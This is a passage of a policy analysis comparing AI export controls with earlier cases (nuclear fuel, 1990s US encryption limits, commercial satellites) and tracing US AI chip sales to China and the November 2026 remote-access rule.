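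Nuclear material is scarce and physical, and governments can track it for decades. In 1994, for example, the EU held an average of 341 tonnes of plutonium, and the European Commission could state that about 31% of it was subject to American rights. A company cannot track the uses of a downloaded AI model like this, because anyone can copy the file. But if the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can cut off a customer's access immediately. Cutting off nuclear fuel takes longer to have an effect, because a power station can run for some time on stockpiled fuel.

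Civilian and military products were also easier to keep apart in the nuclear industry. Fuel enriched to 3% will not make a bomb, so a foreign rule on reactor fuel hardly affected the arsenal. An AI model that writes software for a bank may also find weaknesses in an enemy's network. A foreign rule on AI is therefore more likely to limit military use, unless the company keeps separate versions. To that extent, the reasons for refusing such a rule are stronger than in the nuclear case.

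In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) take a different lesson from nuclear history. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but its civilian nuclear industry and plutonium stockpile would let it build them fairly quickly. They recommend that Europe acquire a similar "AI latency", the ability to produce a good enough model in a crisis. European governments would share computing power and keep teams that could adapt openly available models. Ward-Jackson and McBride consider this more realistic than building a complete European supply of AI technology, which by one estimate would cost $300 billion and take a decade.

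Like Urenco and Eurodif, such a reserve could make an American cut-off somewhat less frightening for Europe. But an adapted older model would be worse than the frontier model it replaced, whereas a reactor runs equally well on Urenco's uranium and American uranium of the same grade.

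## Encryption export limits and their reversal

Encryption software is harder to control than uranium because anyone can copy it. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption during the 1990s, then lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000. As with reactors, the country was limiting its own exports, and no foreign regulator had set a condition. The case still shows how a government behaved when a security control held back a fast-growing industry and foreigners could increasingly get the technology elsewhere.

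### Why encryption counted as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, held most of the knowledge of encryption in the United States until the 1970s. The most advanced methods were secret and used mostly by soldiers, diplomats and spies.

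The government kept encryption on the US Munitions List, which covers military goods that need a State Department licence for export. The National Research Council, whose committee talked to senior officials, found that the controls had two purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption, because foreign governments that adopted it became harder to eavesdrop on. Intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose this advantage. The second was to monitor the industry. A company that wanted to export had to explain how its product worked, and officials could press it to make changes.

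Classifying a product as a munition gave officials great freedom. The State Department, which licensed munitions exports, could take as long as it liked, refuse a licence on broad grounds of national interest and ignore competing foreign products, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department, which handled goods with both civilian and military uses, had to decide within 120 days, give specific grounds for a refusal and consider whether comparable products were available abroad. Exporters could also challenge its decisions in court.

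In practice, officials allowed exports of weak encryption but restricted strong encryption. From 1992, under an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, companies could easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. Banks and the foreign offices of American companies could usually get stronger encryption. The committee found no analysis supporting the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

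A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every added bit doubles the number of possible keys. An eavesdropper with no better method has to try them one by one. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key this way in eight days, using a single $83,000 computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table shows how long it would take to try every key at that speed.

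| Key length | Possible keys | One such computer | A million such computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 1.3 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years | 1 day |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ years |

A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so trying every key takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long. A 128-bit key has 88 more bits than a 40-bit key, which multiplies the time by about 3 × 10²⁶. A student could break the 40-bit export version, a rich government could probably build machines to break 56-bit keys, and nobody could break a 128-bit key by trying every possibility.

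### Weaker products at home

The law put no limit on the encryption that companies could sell inside the United States, so they could offer a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, but they often distributed the weak version at home too. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser in American shops that used 128-bit keys by default. It also offered the browser as a download, which had to be weak enough to export because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped one edition of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but many would not.

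The National Research Council found that writing two versions of a product with different key lengths cost relatively little, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting both cost much more. American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and many therefore designed one product to meet the export rule and sold it everywhere. The Brussels effect works the same way, except that here the rule came from the companies' own government and lowered the standard.

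In the bargaining model, an estimate of *K*, the cost of a separate version, should therefore include both engineering and years of support. The encryption case also shows that a security control can harm security at home. American firms with weak encryption were easier targets for foreign spies, and even firms with strong encryption had to use weak encryption when writing to foreign partners who had nothing better.

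### How much the controls cost

The best-known estimates of lost business came from trade groups whose members wanted to export.

| Trade group | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association | $160 million | Known losses in 1993, from another association's survey |
| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion | Revenue "at risk" in 1993 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion a year | Potential loss of encryption sales in 2000 |
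| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30–60 billion | Potential loss of related computer sales in 2000 |

The lowest figure is less than 0.1% of the American information technology market, which was worth about $193 billion in 1993. The Business Software Alliance's range is 3 to 5% of that market. Ray Ozzie, who presented that range to Congress, had a direct interest in the outcome because he ran Iris Associates, which developed the office program Lotus Notes.

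Much of the gap comes from what each group counted. Customers bought Lotus Notes to work together on documents, but they would not have bought it without encryption. If export rules prevented a sale, the loss could be counted as the price of the whole program or only the small part that paid for encryption. Some losses also went unrecorded, since a foreign buyer who expected trouble with licences might never approach an American company. The National Research Council could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100. It put the minimum at a few hundred million dollars a year and expected even that to grow quickly.

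Officials thought the industry's figures were much too high, and told the council that the controls did no harm to foreign sales. This weakens the case as evidence for the argument about AI, because a government that doubts it is losing anything has not shown that it will sacrifice trade for security. Officials may also not have heard all of the companies' complaints. Some firms would speak to the committee only in confidence, because they feared that open criticism would hurt their next licence application or their chances of winning defence contracts.

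### The dispute over access to keys

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies kept copies of the keys. Investigators with legal authority could then obtain the keys and listen. The government spent most of the decade promoting the general method, called key escrow or key recovery. In 1995 it offered easier exports for software with keys of up to 64 bits if a suitable body held copies of the keys. In 1996 it extended the offer to products with recoverable keys of any length.

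The policy was meant to secure both the sales and the intelligence, but foreign customers had little reason to buy encryption that Washington could read. In 1998 an advisory committee to the Commerce Department complained that the policy had damaged trust in American products generally. Foreign governments and competitors were falsely telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a 1999 survey by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, reproduces the complaint.

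The US government had less bargaining power over free software than over companies. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years over a possible breach of the export rules, though even a conviction would not have recovered the copies already abroad. They closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

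In February 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, filed a lawsuit that threatened the export rules. He had devised an encryption method and wanted to publish it with a program that used it, and he argued that the government could not require a licence for what amounted to speech. In April 1996 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counted as speech for this purpose. An appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999 but later agreed to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court never decided the question.

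### Advice to relax the controls

The National Research Council published its report in 1996, during this dispute. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had clearance to see classified material, and they concluded that people could debate the policy sensibly without seeing it. Their conclusion countered a common official claim that critics would change their minds if they knew what the government knew.

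The National Research Council recommended that the government relax the controls step by step but not abolish them, starting by making 56-bit encryption easy to export. It thought the controls had slowed the worldwide use of encryption, but that encryption would inevitably spread in the long run because knowledge crosses borders more easily than products. Keeping some controls would give the intelligence agencies time to adapt.

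The report also gave security reasons for selling more. If foreign companies took over the market, the United States would learn less about the encryption used worldwide, because it could no longer inspect the products before export. Foreign governments might also persuade their companies to sell weak encryption to American firms. In the bargaining model's terms, the committee thought losing the market would increase the danger to the country (*q*), and the danger from selling (*p*) would shrink as encryption spread anyway.

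The administration followed some of this advice. In November 1996 the White House acknowledged the growing civilian use of encryption and the market's importance to the American economy, and moved commercial products to the Commerce Department's list. But the change was limited, because Executive Order 13026 exempted encryption from the usual requirement that Commerce take foreign availability into account. The department could consider whether foreigners sold comparable products, but it did not have to issue a licence even if they did. The exemption suggests that the administration saw foreign products as a possible threat.

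### The 1999 survey of foreign products

In 1996 both sides of the export debate could cite evidence about foreign competition. One survey had found hundreds of foreign encryption products, while a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The National Research Council thought both sides were partly right. It examined brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious weaknesses, including a British product that accepted a one-character key, but it had no reason to think comparable American products were more secure. American companies' main advantage was that they built encryption into programs people already wanted.

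By June 1999, Hoffman and colleagues had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used one of five algorithms that the researchers classed as strong. They judged that foreign and American products were, on average, comparable in quality.

Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, paid for part of the study, and two of its authors worked for Network Associates, an American security company. The count is also a poor measure of market share, because a product with ten customers counts the same as one with ten million. But even a small foreign share could undermine the controls, which were meant to keep strong encryption from foreign governments and armies, because a determined buyer needed only one good product.

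The German company Brokat shows how restricting a minor feature could cost American companies a much larger market. According to the advisory committee's 1998 report, Brokat scarcely existed four years earlier. It entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, then won half the European market and enough American customers to open an office in the United States. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. The committee included industry representatives, and Brokat may have had other strengths, but the example fits the council's warning that foreign competitors would be hard to dislodge once customers had built systems around their products.

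### The government gives way

The government eased the export limits in stages. On 16 September 1998, Vice President Gore announced that companies could export strong encryption for finance, health care and electronic commerce, according to the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999). On 16 September 1999, the administration announced that it would open almost the whole commercial market.

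The new rules of January 2000 let companies export encryption of any strength to foreign firms and individuals without a licence (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations*, 2000). Companies could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments. Most products still needed a single technical review. Later that year, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the distinction between government and private buyers in the EU and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia.

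Some controls remained. The relaxed rules excluded seven countries that the administration accused of sponsoring terrorism. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists three controls that the government kept: review before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. The United States therefore stopped trying to control the commercial market but kept some control over sales to the buyers it had most wanted to overhear.

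For years the government accepted lost sales for the sake of intelligence, as the argument about AI would lead us to expect. Contrary to that argument, it then relaxed the export limits as the market grew.

### Why it gave way

Foreign availability and free copying probably did the most to make the controls pointless. Refusing a licence to an American company protected very little if a foreign army could download PGP or buy a Swiss product. This made the controls unlikely to last, but it doesn't explain why they fell in 1999. The same had been largely true since the early 1990s, yet the government had resisted change for years, and the number of foreign products rose by less than a quarter between the last two surveys.

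Politics also helps explain the timing of the reversal. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the Senate Commerce Committee had approved a bill to loosen the controls, and that a House bill had also advanced through committees. By acting first, the administration could keep the technical reviews and reports that the bills would have removed. Officials also threatened a veto. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said the House bill, the Safe Act, would make only spies safe. CIOL, a trade publication, wrote that pressure from industry lobbies was beginning to hurt the Democrats' chances in the 2000 election.

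The day after the announcement, the journalist Declan McCullagh asked in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* (McCullagh, 1999) why Attorney General Janet Reno now supported foreign sales of encryption when she had warned Congress about it only that July. Reno conceded that the policy would lead more criminals and terrorists to use encryption. Her view of the danger had apparently not changed, so other considerations must have outweighed it.

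The courts' influence on the reversal is harder to assess. Bernstein won in May, four months before the announcement, and a final defeat could have ended the government's power to license source code. But his case concerned publication by a mathematician, and it would not necessarily have freed Microsoft to sell finished software. It gave the government more reason to adopt narrower rules it could defend than to open the whole commercial market.

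Hamre said the new policy was better for security. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), he declined to call the change a relaxation and denied that the administration had sacrificed national security to please the industry. He said that the Defense Department had written the first draft of the policy, and that the department was the country's largest user of computer networks and needed strong encryption to protect itself.

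Hamre had a motive to say this, since he spoke for the armed forces, and they would look weak if they admitted defeat by software companies. His argument was also sound. According to *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999), the Pentagon had 2.1 million computers, and 95% of its communications used public circuits or commercial hardware and software. If export rules discouraged American companies from building good encryption into their products, the Pentagon would buy the weaker products too. But most of this was already true in 1996, when the council made much the same case. The security argument probably made it easier for the Pentagon to accept a change that business and Congress were demanding.

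The government gave way when the controls were losing sales for companies and also helping security less and harming it more. A government that still expected a large military benefit from a control might have held out much longer, so the case does not show that commercial pressure would eventually override security concerns about AI.

### Commercial satellites

Congress tightened export controls on satellites in the same year that the administration decided to relax those on encryption. American companies had helped investigate failed Chinese launches of their satellites, and critics feared that their help would improve China's missiles. From 1999, commercial satellites counted as munitions, and even sales to allies needed a State Department licence.

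American manufacturers then lost market share, and a European competitor offered satellites without controlled American parts so that customers could avoid the licences. The industry blamed the controls, but demand for communications satellites also slumped after the internet boom, and European governments had long supported their own manufacturers. With so few orders each year, nobody can say with confidence how much of the decline the controls caused.

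Congress passed a law in December 2012 that allowed the president to relax the rules, and in 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list. Exports to China remained banned. The United States had kept the controls for well over a decade despite complaints about lost sales, and it eased them mainly for friendly countries. The controls could last partly because a satellite is a large physical object that few companies can build. But the delay is weaker evidence of resolve than it looks, because the president could not make the change until Congress acted.

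### How far AI resembles encryption

Once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, no later control can recall the copies, as was the case with PGP. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. A government that restricts a closed model may therefore gain only a few months before foreigners can download something comparable.

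How much those months matter depends on how fast the frontier moves. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated for cyber tasks, a model four months behind would manage tasks a little more than half as long as the leader's. This comparison is rough because Epoch's estimate is not specific to cyber tasks, but it suggests a real difference. In encryption, that kind of gap eventually disappeared. Once keys were too long for anyone to search, a Finnish product with a sound 128-bit cipher protected a message as well as an American one, and foreign availability was complete. An AI model a few months behind can substitute for the leader only for some purposes.

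Frontier models are also harder to develop independently than encryption software was. A competent programmer could turn a published encryption method into a working program on an ordinary computer. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of scarce chips, whose export the United States also restricts, so a foreign company that knows the methods may still be unable to use them. Customers of a closed model never receive a copy, although a thief might take one. Controls on closed frontier models should therefore last longer than controls on encryption did, but most of that difference would disappear if a developer close to the frontier kept publishing its weights.

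The technology's defensive value is a reason to restrict it less. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers break in, but it also helps banks and hospitals find the flaws first. American agencies use software written all over the world, so they benefit when foreign developers can repair it. The encryption rules dealt with a similar problem by making exceptions for banks and American-controlled firms, and in the 1990s those exceptions grew until they covered almost the whole commercial market. OpenAI similarly planned to give a small group of testers Astra's most advanced cyber functions. Access to AI could widen as the encryption exceptions did, as more customers show a legitimate need.

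### Which predictions survive

This case still supports the prediction that states will forgo sales, but only modestly. The United States blocked profitable exports of encryption for years, but officials doubted the losses, and nobody could show that they were large.

The encryption case contradicts the prediction that states keep export controls in place even as losses mount. The satellite case fits better because those controls lasted well over a decade, but Congress eventually allowed the president to relax them too. In both cases the government kept restrictions on the buyers that worried it most. The prediction could be revised to say that states relax security controls for allies first and keep them longest for rivals, which would be encouraging for European customers.

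Companies obeyed the law but looked for ways around it. RSA Data Security, an American encryption company, announced a partnership to fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software, which might be stronger than anything RSA could easily export. The industry also lobbied until the US government changed course. This is evidence against the third prediction's claim that companies cannot undo their home state's policy. However, encryption companies had allies in Congress and, by 1999, the support of the Defense Department, while an AI company that wanted to keep selling in Europe might have neither.

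The fourth prediction, that states refuse foreign constraints as well as sales, remains untested because the dispute involved no foreign government's rule. The National Research Council did warn that once the United States relaxed its export controls, other countries might restrict encryption imports and demand access to keys on their own terms. It expected American companies to respond by preparing product families they could adapt to each country's requirements, and it did not suggest that they would abandon those markets.

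## AI chip sales to China

Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run frontier models. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. This is the longest case so far of a state giving up sales of AI technology, so it shows how a government behaves as the losses continue each year.

China should also be the easiest customer for the United States to give up, since the bargaining model implied that a government worried mainly about China would give up sales there long before sales to Europe. If Washington has hesitated to refuse its main rival, it would probably hesitate more over allies, but it might still be lenient with Europe even if it has been firm with China.

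### From the first controls to a share of revenue

The United States introduced the controls on 7 October 2022. New rules in October 2023 kept the licence requirement for all of China, according to National Law Review (2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Squire Patton Boggs (2024) described further rules in December 2024 as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry.

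These aims come close to the argument's first premise, that governments see AI as a decisive military asset. But Nvidia designed slower chips for China that the controls didn't cover, and when the 2023 rules restricted those, it designed another, the H20. Chips, like encryption software before them, could be sold in weaker versions, so Nvidia could keep part of the Chinese market while the government kept the best chips out of it.

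In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia wrote down the value of inventory it had made for China. Sales became possible again later that year on new terms. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, agreed to give the US government 15% of the company's revenue from AI chips in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

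Taking 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China does not make the chip less useful to an army. If US officials had believed that the H20 could help China defeat the United States, 15% would have been far too little compensation. They probably thought that the chip was not very dangerous, or that China would find a substitute anyway.

### Permission to sell the H200

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, though it is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping and after months of lobbying by Huang, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, BIS changed its rules to consider licence applications for the H200, a similar AMD chip, and comparable products case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

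Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for exporting the chips. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. Because the chips passed through the United States, the US government could collect a 25% tariff on them.

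Officials let China buy more computing power but capped its purchases at half the number of the same chips sold to American customers. They still banned exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The policy was meant to earn money from China while keeping the United States ahead.

The bargaining model gives a rough idea of how little danger officials must have seen in the sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its best quarter under the new policy. If strategic defeat would cost the United States $10 trillion, as in the earlier example, those sales were worth making only if they raised the chance of defeat by less than 0.024 percentage points, or about 1 in 4,200. Officials could have accepted a higher risk only if they thought the sales also protected the United States in some way.

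By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba was approved for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, while Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD were approved for everything they requested.

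Tencent's approval for 150,000 chips is the hardest to reconcile with a policy that puts security first. Eastland and Ford point out in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military since January 2025. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June 2026, after their approvals, although it had briefly named them in February. BIS replied that applicants had to meet significant additional security requirements. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

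### China's refusal to buy

US approval led to few sales at first. On 14 July 2026, Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He said only a very small quantity had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

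Beijing was holding back imports of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors and depend less on American technology, even though they needed more computing power. In August it began to admit H200s case by case, starting with ByteDance and Tencent. But each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). That month Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

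The figures below show how far demand fell between the first request and delivery. The first two rows include AMD's chips, and the last two come from Reuters reports cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | More than 3.4 million |
| The Commerce Department approved, by May 2026 | 879,868 |
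| H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained | About 10,000 |

Nvidia's low sales in China are a poor measure of what the United States was willing to give up, because for much of 2026 the American government was willing to let the company sell there and it was the Chinese government that stopped most of the trade.

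China had its own reason to refuse American chips. The United States had stopped and resumed H20 sales within a few months in 2025, so a Chinese company that relied on American chips could expect to lose its supply in the next dispute. An exporter can lose a market it wanted to keep this way, since, as Leicht warns, importers will build their own technology if they cannot trust the exporter's terms.

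### Nvidia's halt

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. This was about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1% in the quarter before. The sales figure covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, and Nvidia did not give a separate figure for the H200.

On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. The halt included shipments that the United States had already approved. Kress did not give a reason or say whether Nvidia would resume. The company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, again including none from data-centre computing in China.

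She was in charge because Huang had left five days earlier. Nvidia announced on 12 November that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), the board said he had resigned voluntarily after the disclosure of personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, and that it did not intend to reinstate him. Huang had told employees he had been unfaithful to his wife.

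Press reports alleged a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. That suspicion remains an allegation. When Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation on 8 November, it said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised the company's secrets or national security, according to Beebom's *NVIDIA President Jensen Huang Resigns, Board Names Interim CEO* (2026). A House committee still saw significant security concerns and asked Huang for a closed briefing (ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*).

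The halt has several possible causes. Beijing was still keeping out most of the chips, so Nvidia may have had few deliveries left to make. The company was also under pressure in Congress, and on the day of Kress's statement it announced a board committee on national security and export controls. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, thought Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators. If Wu is right, Nvidia gave up sales that the law allowed, which would support the prediction that companies go along with their home state. But under Huang, Nvidia had lobbied for permission to make those sales and got it.

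### The November 2026 rule

By then Chinese companies had also begun renting American chips. As controls on sales to China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there could serve Chinese customers over the internet without the chips entering China.

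Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, anyone who exports advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to a company based in China or in another country on a list of mostly arms-embargoed states. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, wherever they are. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in a listed country, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary.

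Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. Twelve million units therefore equals about 760 H200s, or a smaller number of newer chips. The Commerce Department had approved the sale of almost 200 times that many to Tencent alone.

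Chips already abroad can also need a licence. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, its owner or operator must apply for one. Exporters must check who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre will not answer, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

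The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, except for certain preapproved organisations.

BIS gives military reasons in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). With enough rented computing power, it argues, a foreign state could train models that help it develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage. But the rule also makes room for business:

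- BIS will consider each application for a data centre that serves Chinese companies and may approve it.
- Chinese retailers and social media companies can keep renting chips for systems that recommend products or posts.
- Companies with American headquarters need no licence to receive chips in the five countries, though they or their suppliers must report the shipments.

The last exemption may even move business to American cloud companies, since their local competitors now face more delay.

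In an unusual step, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this as a sign of a split between agencies. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. It now says its October 2023 rule already barred renting chips to Chinese companies, a claim that the law firm Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

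European companies may need American permission too. A data centre in Frankfurt that rents more than 760 H200s to a Chinese company falls under the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns operators in allied countries to check their customers.

Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC soon halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, because the rule also tightened controls on chips designed by Chinese firms and made abroad. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not specify them.

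On 1 December, lawyers still described the rule as in force, but it may change because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions. So Treasury, which had helped write the new limit on renting, was content to leave the H200 policy unchanged.

### The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

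The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's framework from January 2025. The framework would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world, with different terms for different groups of countries, but the government never enforced it. After protests from industry and partner countries, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

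Repeal of the framework benefited, among others, the EU member states whose chip purchases it had limited. This suggests that a security control on friendly countries is hard to sustain when it costs American companies much business. But the protests may not have decided the repeal, since the new administration also disagreed with the old one about policy. Repeal also removed the framework's control on model weights, though by then the government had found another way to restrict foreign access to particular models.

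### Whether selling chips helps or harms American security

Supporters of denying China AI chips argue that computing power limits what it can do with AI, and that every chip it obtains helps its armed forces. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the Commerce Department seriously reviewed the H200 approvals. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule, saying it closed "dangerous export control loopholes".

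Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*), which gives the controls some support. Losing rented American chips would have mattered much less if Chinese chips had been good substitutes. Such substitutes were evidently still limited, so denying access could slow Chinese developers. But the controls don't block all access. The same article describes a study of leading Chinese models whose published weights contain numerical patterns that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The developers may have rented or smuggled the chips.

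Huang argued for years against keeping American chip companies out of China. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He thought their absence would help Chinese competitors. Kessler likewise said in January that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch, and their spending will fund the next generation of American chips.

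Both parts of this case have weakened. China can become dependent on American chips only if it buys them, and Beijing left 600,000 of them sitting in Hong Kong because it did not want to be dependent. Advocates of sales can plausibly reply that earlier American controls made Beijing wary. But after four years of changing rules, Beijing would find it hard to believe a promise to sell freely from now on.

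Nvidia does not need Chinese customers to fund its research. At its gross margin of 74.8% in the October quarter, its Chinese sales would have brought in about $1.8 billion after production costs, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter. The argument that sales to China are needed to fund research could be stronger for AI developers, whose training costs are high relative to their income, or for Nvidia itself in a slump.

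The government has adopted parts of both positions. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, promotes packages of American chips, models and software to foreign buyers to keep them from relying on Chinese technology. When BIS announced the November rule, it repeated the United States' commitment to the global adoption of its technology for legitimate commercial purposes (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Official policy is therefore to sell widely but keep the newest chips from China, while the sale of older chips to China remains disputed. Because the government wants foreigners to depend on American AI, it has a strategic reason to keep American AI in the European market, even if it dislikes European rules.

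### Security and commerce in the record

The United States has put security first for the most advanced chips. It has not allowed sales of Blackwell or Rubin chips to China, despite lobbying by one of the world's most valuable companies and Trump's wish for good relations with Xi. The administration even announced the November rule days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. The controls have generally expanded since 2022, though "in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster.

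For chips below that level, US policy looks like repeated bargaining. Washington restricted sales of the H20, then allowed them in exchange for a share of the revenue. It had a presumption of denial for H200 sales, then approved hundreds of thousands of the chips, with a tariff. These reversals count against the prediction that states persist as their losses mount. They also show that one company could change its home state's policy while its chief executive had influence with the president.

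Refusing to sell China the best chips also cost the United States very little. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell those chips to other buyers at about the same price. Its revenue rose by $19.6 billion between the July and October quarters, an increase about eight times as large as its licensed sales to China.

The November rule may eventually test this. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That would be 10 to 14% of the current annual rate. Kress replied that the rule would not reduce revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. She may well be right for now. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia will start to lose substantial revenue, and the government will have to decide whether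 keeping computing power from China is worth that loss.

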